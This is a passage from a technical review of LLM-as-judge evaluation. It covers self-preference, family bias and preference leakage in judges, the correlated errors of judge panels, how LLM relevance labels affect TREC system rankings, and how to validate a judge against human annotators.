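| 3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
| 14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest judge votes for the better and the worse answer equally often, no matter which model wrote the worse one. Since its own answers are usually worse, this gives them far more wins than they should get, which the DBG score counts as bias. The 32B judge makes fewer mistakes, but it votes for its own worse answers about twice as often as for other models'. Its self-preference is easier to see because it can otherwise tell good answers from bad ones.

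Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, also found that stronger models are often more biased. They tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other LLMs had scored within 0.25 points of each other out of 10. They measured how often each judge chose its own answer, then subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that excluded its answers. On deliberately hard cases, people's groupings of similar answers matched the LLMs' classification of pairs 79.8% of the time. But the two scoring models typically differed by 0.38 points on the same answer, which is more than the 0.25-point cutoff, so many of the pairs treated as equal may not have been.

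### How far the findings conflict

Ansari and colleagues found self-preference in every judge they tested, while Roytburg and colleagues could confirm it in only about half of their cases. The medical judges' rankings don't look like guesses, so uncertainty probably doesn't explain the difference. A judge that guessed would give its own answers an average position of 4.5 in a list of eight, but GPT-5.6 Sol gave its answers an average position of 1.7 and GPT-5.6 Terra 1.4. Guessing would also produce the largest bias in the models with the weakest answers, because it would lift those answers from about seventh place to the middle. The two Qwen models had the weakest answers, but neither had a large bias.

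The two studies are therefore mostly compatible. Roytburg and colleagues tested much older models, and their baseline discredits many reports of self-preference in small judges and on mathematics. A clear self-preference remains in several larger judges and on tasks where quality is partly a matter of taste, which are closer to the medical experiment. Neither study measures how often a strong recent judge wrongly favours itself in cases where the right verdict is known.

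### Rubrics with checkable answers

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, come closer to doing so. They had 12 models judge whether answers met individual written criteria. On IFEval, the criteria are instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas. On LiveCodeBench, they are tests that a piece of code has to pass. The true verdict is known in both cases, so the researchers could count how often each judge passed an answer that had failed. Their measure is

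(false-pass rate for the judge's own answers) / (average false-pass rate for unrelated models' answers),

where 1 means no self-preference. The table shows four of the judges. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, has no program to check its criteria, so its figures treat the majority verdict of five models as the truth.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
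| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

Eight of the 12 judges clearly favoured their own code, but only two clearly favoured their own outputs on IFEval. GPT-5's IFEval figure is too uncertain to count. A precise criterion therefore doesn't prevent self-preference, though the effect depends heavily on the judge and the task. On HealthBench, Llama 4 Maverick judged itself more harshly than it judged other models.

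GPT-5's ratio of 20 compares rates that are mostly small, because GPT-5 judged 97% of all the code tests correctly. Its own failures may also be harder to spot, because a strong programmer makes subtler mistakes. To check this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only the tests that both had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 against GPT-OSS-120B and 12.3 against Qwen3 235B. Each of these ratios is based on just over 200 tests and has a wide margin of error, but the lowest plausible value for any of them is about 3. On HealthBench, the same check gave ratios of 1.3 to 1.5.

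This is the best evidence that a strong judge can wrongly favour its own work, though the cause may not be ordinary favouritism. A model that misread the problem when writing the code may misread it the same way when checking the code. Two programs can also fail the same test for different reasons, one of them harder to see.

On HealthBench, GPT-5 favoured its own answers by about 4.6 points out of 100, after adjusting for its general strictness as a judge. Self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for those about accuracy, so subjective criteria are the ones to check first. Pombal and colleagues also compared judging formats on IFEval and found more self-preference in pairwise comparisons than with rubrics.

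Splitting a verdict into parts may also reduce self-preference in pairwise judging. When Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers on separate dimensions instead of giving one overall verdict, self-preference fell by 31.5% on average.

### Candidate strength and family preference

Family preference has the same confound as self-preference, and a natural way of measuring it gives the wrong answer. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, judges from each family compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge assessed its own answers, so the experiment concerns family preference, not self-preference.

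In each comparison, the judge gives 1 point to the winner and 0 to the loser, or 0.5 to each in a tie. A family's support from a judge is its average score over all its comparisons. Each comparison splits one point between two families, so a judge's support for the four families always adds up to 2.

The obvious measure is a judge's support for its own family minus its average support for the other three. Each judge's support for the four families sums to 2. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620 and the others an average of (2 − 0.620) / 3 = 0.460, a difference of 0.160. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497 and the others an average of (2 − 0.497) / 3 = 0.501, a difference of −0.004. By this measure, the Qwen judge is heavily biased towards its own family and the Yi judge isn't.

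But Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's were the weakest. The better comparison keeps the candidate fixed and changes the judge, as in the medical experiment. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620, which is 0.076 more than the other three judges' average of 0.544. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497, which is also 0.076 more than the other three judges' average of 0.421.

The difference between the two measures is entirely due to the candidates' strength. Write a judge's support for a candidate as

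support = 0.5 + b + g,

where b is how far the candidate's average support from all four judges lies above or below 0.5, and g is what this particular judge adds. With four families, comparing a judge's own candidate with its other candidates gives (4/3) × (b + g). Comparing different judges of the same candidate gives (4/3) × g. Strength adds 0.084 to Qwen's result on the first measure and takes 0.080 from Yi's.

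With the second measure, all four families show a significant preference, from 0.034 for Llama to 0.084 for Gemma. The average is 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points of support.

Judges might still favour their own family because they detect real merits in its answers that other judges miss. To test this, two people compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them, and agreed on 266. Awuni and colleagues estimated the family effect on the pairs that could be matched with the judges' verdicts, with and without the human verdict as a control. The coefficient barely moved, from 0.370 to 0.382, so quality as these people saw it doesn't explain the preference. However, their labels are a noisy control, because Cohen's kappa between the two annotators was 0.48.

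Familiar wording may explain much more of the preference. The researchers recorded the probability each judge assigned to the words of each answer. On average, a judge gave each token about twice the probability when the text came from its own family. Adding this measure to the statistical model reduced the family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because the same qualities may make an answer predictable to a judge and lead the judge to rate it highly. A direct test would change how predictable the text is without changing its quality.

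Reversing the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases, and in 78.8% for the Gemma judge. Random inconsistency alone would change the winner at most half the time, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability p each time reverses itself with probability 2p(1 − p). Gemma must therefore mostly have been choosing by order. Awuni and colleagues counted every reversal as a tie, which erases any family preference in those pairs. Among the pairs without a reversal, the average preference was 0.211, compared with 0.067 with the ties included. Some judges contributed more of these pairs than others, so the higher figure is not a corrected estimate.

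### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model from a different company if that model learned from the judge's outputs. For example, if the library fine-tunes a small open model on GPT-4o's answers and then uses GPT-4o to compare it with other assistants, the judge may reward habits that the small model picked up from GPT-4o. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*.

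They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small model (the student) on each set of answers. Then they compared the students in pairs, with the two models that had taught them as judges. For students A and B, let w be the win rate a student gets from its own teacher, and m the average of the win rates it gets from both teachers. The preference leakage score is

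½ × [(w(A) − m(A)) / m(A) + (w(B) − m(B)) / m(B)].

If each teacher gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other student 40%, m is 50% for both and the score is 20%.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Every high score involves Gemini, possibly because the score depends on how much the two judges disagree. If GPT-4o and Llama rate the same kind of answer highly, each will give both students similar ratings, and the score will be near zero even if both judges overrate those students compared with other models.

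The effect was weaker when the teacher and judge were less closely related. With Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the score was 23.6% when the teacher was also the judge, and around 20% when the training data came from a student of the judge. When the judge was from the teacher's family, the score was 8.9% for a closely related model and 2.8% for an older one. The score also varied with how the student learned from the teacher. Training a student only on the teacher's choices between pairs of answers gave 5.2%, and showing it a few of the teacher's answers in the prompt, without training, gave −2.7%.

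The judges don't seem to recognise their own students' answers, as they did no better than chance when Li and colleagues asked them to identify these. But a small trained classifier correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the answers do carry traces of the teacher. Rewriting the answers to remove differences in style roughly halved the score for GPT-4o and Gemini, from 17.5% to 9.0% in a later run.

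Adding a warning about the problem to the judge's prompt did not help. On comparisons that people had labelled, GPT-4's errors favoured models trained on its outputs over their opponents by 17.8 points without the warning and 18.3 points with it. Adjusting its verdicts with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points. A more basic problem is that it's hard to know when to look for leakage, because most companies don't disclose which models' outputs they train on. A judge and a candidate from different companies may therefore still be related.

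### Mixed-family panels

The usual remedy is a panel of judges from several families. If eight judges have equal weight, each judge's bias toward its own model is divided by eight in the average. In the medical experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol's own votes improved its average rank by 2.94 / 8 = 0.37 positions. A shift of that size can still change the order of closely ranked models. The full panel gave GPT-5.6 Sol an average rank of 4.30 and Claude Sonnet 5 an average rank of 4.39. Without each model's votes for itself, the averages are about 4.67 and 4.47, which puts Claude Sonnet 5 ahead. Including one judge for every candidate doesn't balance the biases, because some judges favour themselves much more than others. Leaving out each judge's verdicts on its own family's answers is a more direct remedy.

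Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of five models, one from each family, that decided by majority vote. On the code tests, the panel passed GPT-5's failed answers 4.18 times as often as those of unrelated models, down from 20.15 times without the panel. On IFEval, where self-preference was already weak, the panel made no clear difference.

The make-up of a judging panel also affects its results. Awuni and colleagues found that a panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates reached a different result from a balanced panel of all four families in 18.5% of comparisons. Family preference doesn't explain all of this difference, since dropping any one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of the results.

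A panel is also less reliable than its size suggests if its members make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label the logical relation between two sentences, such as whether the second follows from the first. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

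k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent votes. On the main dataset, φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

Choosing judges from different families hardly helped. The average error correlation was 0.389 for pairs of judges from different families and about 0.436 for pairs from the same family. The highest correlation, 0.603, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel with only one judge from each family was worth 1.9 independent votes, fewer than the full panel of nine. So a mixed panel can dilute one judge's preference for its own model, but it does little to reduce errors that models from different companies share.

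The panel also scored about the same as its best single judge on the main dataset (72.0% against 71.8%) and worse on a second dataset (77.7% against 84.2%). This comparison slightly favours the single judge, because Kohli could identify the best one only by checking all nine against the human labels. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, which also requires those labels, added at most 0.2 points.

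Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since people disagreed on many items in the dataset. But when Kohli kept only the items on which at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes. The result was similar on a benchmark of answer pairs (2.0 votes), which suggests that the problem is not specific to sentence relations, though Kohli did not test open-ended scoring. Unanimous verdicts were more accurate than split ones, but they were still wrong on 9.1% of the 319 items in the main dataset on which all nine judges agreed. If the judges' errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%.

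## Whether the biases change system rankings

Many of the biases described so far raise scores. A bias that favours some systems can also change their order, depending on how far apart their scores are. Suppose the library tests four search systems, two that match keywords and two that use an LLM. The table shows their nDCG with human relevance labels and with labels from two imaginary judges. The lenient judge adds 0.10 to every score. The partial judge also adds 0.10 to every score, plus another 0.08 for systems that use an LLM.

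| System | Human labels | Lenient judge | Partial judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (keywords) | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B (LLM) | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| C (keywords) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| D (LLM) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The lenient judge gets every score wrong but ranks the systems correctly. Similarly, LLM filtering made the grammar tests easier but barely changed the ranking of the models. The partial judge ranks B above A because the 0.08 it adds to B's score is larger than the true gap of 0.04. It still ranks C above D because their true gap is 0.10. A bias toward one kind of system therefore reverses only pairs whose true gap is smaller than the bias.

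The partial judge puts five of the six pairs in the right order, so Kendall's tau is 0.67. If the library adds four much worse systems and the judge ranks all four correctly at the bottom, there are 28 pairs and only A and B are reversed. Tau rises to 0.93, but the library would still choose the wrong system. When there are no ties, the share of reversed pairs is (1 − τ) / 2, which is often easier to interpret than tau.

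### Test collections that models write and label

*Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for replacing human work. GPT-4 and T5, a smaller language model, wrote queries from passages. Professional assessors then kept 31 of 97 queries, dropping those that looked unreasonable or had too many or too few relevant passages. The study ranked 31 systems from TREC's 2023 Deep Learning track, which tests passage search, on the remaining queries and compared that ranking with the one from 51 real queries with human labels.

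| Labels for the generated queries | Kendall's tau with the human ranking |
|---|---|
| Human | 0.815 |
| GPT-4 | 0.857 |
| Only the source passage counts as relevant | 0.157 |

GPT-4's labels changed the order of about 7% of the 465 pairs of systems. Some of those changes would probably occur with any new set of queries. *GenTREC* (Türkmen, Kutlu and colleagues, 2025) found that even rankings from different human-made TREC collections usually have a tau below 0.9. GPT-4's labels matched the assessors' poorly on individual passages (Cohen's kappa was 0.26), but the errors had little effect on the order of the systems. The collection still depended on people, who had rejected two thirds of the generated queries.

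The third result shows a problem with tests that accept only the page used to write the question. The assessors found about 40 highly or perfectly relevant passages per generated query, but a system got credit only for returning the one used to write the query. The problem should be smaller on a library website with only one page about recalls.

### YourBench and the MMLU ranking

*YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) tested whether generated questions can reproduce an existing benchmark's ranking of models. The paper's tool wrote multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia pages on seven MMLU subjects. Eight models answered both the generated and the original questions, and the two rankings were identical. Several of the published averages don't match the subject scores, so the table gives averages calculated from those scores.

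| Model | MMLU | Generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.8% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen1 72B | 80.3% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.6% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 66.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.4% | 66.2% |
| Qwen1 7B | 62.0% | 59.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0% | 42.8% |

On the generated questions, the first and last models are 30 points apart, but second, third and fourth place are within 0.6 points of one another. Each average has a standard error of roughly 0.9 points, so the perfect match in the middle of the table is partly due to chance. The generated questions also separate good models less well, since the gap between first and fourth place shrinks from 7.2 points to 4.0.

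Shashidhar and colleagues also report a much weaker rank correlation, 0.30, across the 56 combinations of model and subject. This figure understates how well the test ranks models, because it mixes differences between models with differences between subjects. In social science, for example, most models scored above 80% on MMLU and around 50% on the generated questions. Within international law, the two model rankings differ by only one swap. Since a program scored the answers, the experiment is evidence about generated questions, not LLM judges.

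### LLM labels in the TREC 2024 RAG track

The largest test of LLM judging came from the retrieval task in TREC's 2024 RAG track, where 19 teams submitted 77 runs (a run is one system's results for all the queries). Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, compared rankings based on human labels with rankings based on labels from UMBRELA, a tool that prompts GPT-4o to grade passages from 0 to 3. Assessors fully labelled 27 queries by hand. On those queries, tau was:

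| Measure | Average score over all queries | One query at a time, then averaged |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG, first 20 results | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| nDCG, first 100 results | 0.944 | 0.767 |
| Recall, first 100 results | 0.929 | 0.829 |

Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that UMBRELA's labels can replace human ones for comparing whole runs. The difference between the columns shows why they limit the claim this way. On one query, UMBRELA may wrongly accept a passage that one system ranks first, and on the next, a similar error may help another system. Such errors partly cancel out over many queries, unless they keep helping the same systems. With random samples of nine queries instead of 27, tau for the first measure fell from 0.890 to 0.768.

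UMBRELA was also more lenient than the assessors. It gave a 3, the top grade, to 384 passages that the assessors gave a 2, compared with 263 that both gave a 3. One passage described the Roman general Marius through clues without naming him. UMBRELA identified him and gave the passage a 3, but the assessor gave it a 0. This leniency had little effect on the order of the runs.

The researchers also had assessors label only the passages that UMBRELA had not rejected, with or without seeing its grades. This reduced the number of passages to label by about 40%. Agreement with fully human labelling did not improve, and the researchers concluded that the extra human effort had no obvious benefit. But each method covered different queries, so the comparison can't show which one labels the same query more accurately.

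### Agreement near the top

Clarke and Dietz (2024) reanalysed the same results in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. They note that some of the systems were much worse than the rest, which makes them easy to rank and raises tau. Removing the bottom 15 of 75 systems reduced tau only to 0.84, but among the top 20 systems it was 0.51, meaning about one pair in four changed order. The system ranked first by UMBRELA's labels was fifth by the human labels, and the system ranked first by the human labels was sixth by UMBRELA's.

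Random error could lower tau among the best systems even without bias. Their true scores are close together, so small errors reverse many pairs, and only 27 queries had full human labels. A second group of assessors would probably have reversed some pairs too, but nobody labelled the same queries twice, so it is unclear how much worse UMBRELA did than another human would have. The result does show that a tau of 0.89 across all the systems is weak evidence that the labels can identify the best one.

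### Extra credit for GPT-based systems

*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) returns to the 2023 Deep Learning track to look for a bias toward one kind of system. The data covers the 51 human queries and 31 generated ones, with both human and GPT-4 labels. The paper groups the systems by whether they used GPT models, T5 models, both or neither.

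Many things can affect a score at once, so the researchers used a linear mixed-effects model. It treats each score as a sum:

score = baseline + judge effect + system-type effect + extra credit + query and document features + system offset + remaining error.

The judge effect is the change in a score when GPT-4's labels replace the human ones. Extra credit is how much more the score changes for one type of system than for traditional systems, which use neither GPT nor T5. The system offset allows some systems to be better than others of the same type. Each system contributes many scores, and without the offset the model would treat them as coming from unrelated systems.

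| Effect | nDCG | MAP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 labels instead of human labels | 0.207 | 0.069 |
| Extra credit for GPT-based systems | 0.018 (p = 0.254) | 0.032 (p = 0.006) |
| Extra credit for systems with both GPT and T5 | 0.003 (p = 0.827) | −0.027 (p = 0.014) |

The general increase in nDCG is more than ten times the extra credit for GPT-based systems, and that extra credit is not statistically significant. The increase also varies with features such as query length, so 0.207 is not exactly the average. In mean average precision (MAP), GPT-based systems get statistically significant extra credit. If the other measured features are equal, they score 0.051 lower than traditional systems with human labels and 0.019 lower with GPT-4's labels, so the bias removes more than half of the gap but doesn't reverse it.

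The evidence for this preference is weak. If GPT-4 favours its relatives, systems that combine GPT and T5 should also benefit, but they gained less in MAP than traditional systems did. The model used 5,740 scores, but these came from only 35 systems on 82 queries with two sets of labels. It has no offset for individual queries, so it counts one unusual query as separate evidence from every system. The p-values therefore probably make the results look more certain than they are. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that the bias matters more for absolute scores than for comparisons. These figures fit that conclusion, but one collection is not enough to settle the question.

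### LLM judges and LLM-based rankers

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, found a much larger effect with a more artificial test. They compared 14 systems on queries from TREC's 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks. One was BM25, and seven used language models to reorder BM25's first 100 results, as many search systems do. The other six were "oracles" that reordered the same results using the human labels. One oracle put them in the best possible order, and the other five swapped some good passages with bad ones. The table shows nDCG for the top ten results in 2019.

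| System | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro labels |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| RankT5 | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash ranker | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Perfect oracle | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Oracle with the best and worst results swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels gave every LLM-based ranker a higher score than the perfect oracle. Over all 14 systems, tau was only 0.08. In the published scores, Gemini's labels and the human labels agreed on the order of 19 of the 21 pairs of LLM-based rankers and 12 of the 15 pairs of oracles. But Gemini's labels scored the LLM-based ranker higher in all 42 comparisons with an oracle, while the human labels did so in only five. As with the partial judge in the invented table, the errors are mainly in comparisons between the two kinds of system.

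The oracles make the effect look larger than it would be for real systems. Researchers built them from the same human labels later used to score them, so they benefit from every mistake in those labels. If an assessor wrongly gave a passage the top grade, the perfect oracle ranks it near the top and gets full credit for it. A second assessor might also score the oracle lower, perhaps below the best LLM-based rankers. Scoring the same 14 systems with that assessor's labels would show how much of the reversal is due to the LLM judge.

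A likely explanation for the result is that LLM rankers and LLM judges make similar mistakes about relevance. A ranker puts a passage that merely sounds relevant near the top, and the judge then accepts it as relevant. A preference for LLM-written text doesn't explain the result, because all the systems reordered the same passages. Balog and colleagues also had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite passages for 4,000 query-passage pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did not grade the rewritten versions higher.

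### Grading a system with the model it uses

A search system can go further and use the judge to order its results. Clarke and Dietz describe a TREC 2024 team, WaterlooClarke, that did something close to this by having GPT-4o judge passages from 15 preliminary runs and sorting them by its judgments. The resulting run ranked fifth by UMBRELA's labels and 28th by the human labels.

Using an LLM this way isn't necessarily cheating, because it can improve a search. Another of the team's runs reordered a baseline's results with a different LLM prompt and moved from ninth to fourth place by the human labels. Developers therefore have a good reason to build LLM judging into their systems even if they don't want to exploit the test.

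To see what would happen if every system used UMBRELA to rerank its results, Clarke and Dietz reordered all the submitted systems' results by UMBRELA's grades and scored them again. The systems improved when scored with human assessors' labels, but the ranking of systems based on UMBRELA's grades agreed less with the ranking based on human labels than it had before.

| Systems compared | Tau, original results | Tau, reordered by UMBRELA |
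|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 by UMBRELA's labels, but only 0.68 to 0.72 by the human ones. This is circularity, meaning that the test mostly measures how well a system reproduces the judge's labels. The simulation is an extreme case, because the systems used the same grades that were later used to score them. Tau may also have fallen partly because the systems became more alike, which makes them harder to rank. The negative tau for the top five is weak evidence, since it means that seven of the ten pairs were reversed, and a random order would reverse at least that many about a quarter of the time.

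Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) show in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* that high overall agreement doesn't rule out circularity. They used each of eight re-rankers, which are models trained to reorder search results, as a judge. A re-ranker sorts passages by a relevance score, and as a judge it marks those scoring above a cut-off as relevant. When it judges its own ranking, every passage it marks relevant therefore comes before every passage it doesn't, so no other order of those results can score higher.

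As expected, each judge rated its own re-ranker highest, followed by others from the same family. Yet the ranking that one of these judges, Rank1-14B, gave the 35 systems in the 2023 Deep Learning track closely matched the ranking based on human labels, with a tau of 0.91 for MAP, compared with 0.85 for UMBRELA. A team that looked only at these figures would choose Rank1-14B as its judge and could not then fairly test a system that uses it.

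A judge from another model family may help. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which describes a way to generate questions for evaluating long reports, found that its method held up in a test for circularity when it combined a different model family with explicit links to source documents. But a different family may not be enough by itself, because most of the rankers that Gemini favoured in Balog and colleagues' experiment used T5 or other non-Gemini models.

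### Changing the retriever or the answering model

Generated questions can also be fair to all systems in one comparison but favour some systems in another. Van Elburg and colleagues illustrate this with four datasets of about 100 human-written questions each, and a similar number of questions written by GPT-4o. They ranked RAG systems on both sets and compared the rankings using several measures of answer quality.

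In the first experiment, four systems used the same LLM to write answers but retrieved different amounts of text. One retrieved a single passage, one retrieved up to five, and two retrieved up to ten, one of which required a minimum similarity to the question. The rankings mostly agreed, with an average tau of 0.84 when the researchers scored answers with BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with the reference answer, and 0.67 when they used a measure of similarity in meaning.

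In the second experiment, retrieval stayed the same and the answering model changed. The five candidates were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model, which was missing from one dataset. Agreement was much lower than in the first experiment, and tau was negative for some combinations of dataset and measure.

Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that differences in style explain the contrast. A question that suits an LLM's style helps every system when they all use that LLM, but may help some more than others when the LLMs differ. GPT-4o may have benefited from having written the test. The first comparison was also easier because more retrieved text usually helped, while the second had no such simple pattern.

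Both experiments are small. Four systems make only six pairs, so a random order would reach a tau of at least 0.67 one time in six. The researchers ran no significance tests, so the best evidence for their findings is that similar patterns appeared across datasets and measures. Even in the first experiment, the rankings barely agreed on context precision, which measures whether the useful passages come first. Its average tau was only 0.08. Nearly every setting scored well on the generated questions because the first passage was usually enough to answer them, but the human questions often needed more than one.

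The result also doesn't hold for every change of retriever. In Warsaw, generated questions wrongly favoured a hybrid retriever, probably because of their length. The amount of text retrieved isn't directly related to a question's wording in this way.

### Choosing between close systems

The TREC 2024 figures give a rough idea of the risk for the library when it chooses between two systems. Human and LLM labels would disagree about which was better roughly 5% of the time for two runs picked at random from all 77, and 24% of the time for two picked from the top 20. Most teams are choosing between strong systems, because they have already ruled out the weak candidates or are testing a small change to a good system.

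Agreement on a ranking is therefore good evidence only if the ranked systems are about as close in quality as the ones the team wants to compare and differ in the same ways. A high tau for 30 keyword systems doesn't show that a judge can compare keyword search with an LLM-based ranker, and a high tau for retriever settings doesn't show that a test can compare Claude with GPT.

Whether the system rankings change also depends on the measure used to score the systems. Türkmen and colleagues had an LLM write a whole collection of documents for existing TREC topics and treated each document as relevant to the topic it was written for. When they counted relevant documents among the first 100 results, the ranking of search systems matched TREC's almost perfectly (tau was 1.0 and 0.95 on two collections). The ranking was very different when they counted only the first ten results, which are the ones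 most people see.

LLM labels can put systems in the correct order and still be wrong about which differences are statistically significant. Rank correlation doesn't measure this, as Otero and Parapar (2024) point out in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*. In Balog and colleagues' 2019 data, human labels showed a significant difference between RankT5 and one of the other rankers (p < 0.001), but Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels did not. In both years, Gemini's labels also showed a significant difference between two rankers where the human labels showed none. A developer who relied on Gemini could have dropped a real improvement or kept a change that made no difference.

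TREC still uses both kinds of label. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports human-based scores for 22 topics and automated scores for the 46 submitted retrieval runs. A library with a small budget could instead use LLM labels to eliminate clearly weak systems, then pay people to label the results of the two or three that remain. If a system uses the same model as the judge, the library should skip the LLM screening for that system and have people label its results from the start.

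## How human annotators check questions and judges

Before the library uses LLM labels to rule out weak systems, it needs to know how often those labels are wrong. It can find out by comparing some of them with human labels, but a careless study can make a poor judge look good, and the human labels can be wrong even in a careful one.

### What to validate

The library would need different people to check whether its generated questions are realistic, whether its answer key is right, and whether its judge marks answers correctly. To check realism, it should compare the generated questions with a sample of questions from students. A librarian should check the key, preferably by answering each question from the lending rules before seeing the recorded answer, because an answer like "ten days" looks plausible to someone who only has to approve it. Annotators who check the judge's verdicts need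 to see the same question, key and answer that the judge sees.

A benchmark can pass one of these checks and fail another. In *Beyond Social Pressure*, Au and Noronha (2026) tested whether philosophical arguments make models abandon reasonable positions. They wrote 40 of their 90 questions themselves and generated the other 50. They checked that the generated questions followed the same template, compared the philosophical claims with an encyclopedia, and had people label a sample of the judge's verdicts. These steps don't show whether users argue with chatbots in this way.

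### Rare errors and high agreement

Suppose the library draws 100 answers at random, and its staff find 95 good and 5 bad. A judge that passes everything agrees with the staff 95% of the time, although it has caught no errors. Cohen's kappa exposes the problem. The staff pass 95% of the answers and the judge passes all of them, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, and

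κ = (0.95 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95) = 0.

Another judge might catch all five bad answers but wrongly reject five good ones. It also agrees with the staff 95% of the time, but its kappa is 0.64. The LLMs described earlier that checked grammar pairs had the same problem.

Real judges show the same gap between accuracy and kappa. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *BIASTRACE*, used DeepSeek-V3.2 to label the reasoning that models write before they answer questions about social groups. They compared its labels with human ones:

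| Label | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an unsupported assumption about a group | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Acknowledges possible bias | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Uses outside knowledge of the topic | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Unresolved | 0.77 | 0.07 |

The judge is more accurate on "unresolved" than on "uses outside knowledge", but it does hardly better than chance on "unresolved" when measured by kappa. Ramineni and colleagues dropped that label, along with another whose kappa was below 0.3.

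### Sampling

Five bad answers are too few to measure how well a judge detects errors. A judge that catches four of them could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The library needs more answers that are likely to be bad. When Ramineni and colleagues sampled reasoning for people to label, they gave wrong answers 80% of the weight, although the models had answered fewer than 10% of the questions wrongly. Chehbouni and colleagues recommend combining a random sample with hard cases, such as items on which annotators disagree.

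Adding bad answers to the sample also changes the results. Suppose a judge catches 60% of bad answers and passes 96% of good ones:

| | Half the sample is bad | 5% of the sample is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 78% | 94% |
| Kappa | 0.56 | 0.48 |

The judge is the same in both columns, but agreement rises while kappa falls. Reporting the 60% and the 96% separately is more useful, because they still apply when the share of bad answers changes, as long as the bad answers are of a similar kind. If the library picks answers by the judge's verdict, say 50 passed and 50 rejected, it has to weight the results by how often the judge gives each verdict before reporting these rates.

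The sample should also cover every system the judge will score. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) investigated whether three models give different advice depending on the user's name. They sent the models identical requests in Spanish under Chilean names associated with different genders and social classes, and LLM judges scored the answers from 1 to 5 for technicality and helpfulness. People checked 198 answers, all from GPT-4o mini. Abeliuk and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't establish how reliable the judges are on the other two models.

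### Guidelines, blinding and annotators

Annotators often interpret the same instructions differently, so a small pilot is worthwhile before the main study. In BIASTRACE, two authors labelled 12 examples, discussed the definitions and revised them. Their kappa rose from 0.25 to 1.00 for "acknowledges possible bias" and from 0.40 to 0.82 for overthinking. The later figures measure agreement on the same 12 examples, so new examples are needed to test whether the revised definitions work.

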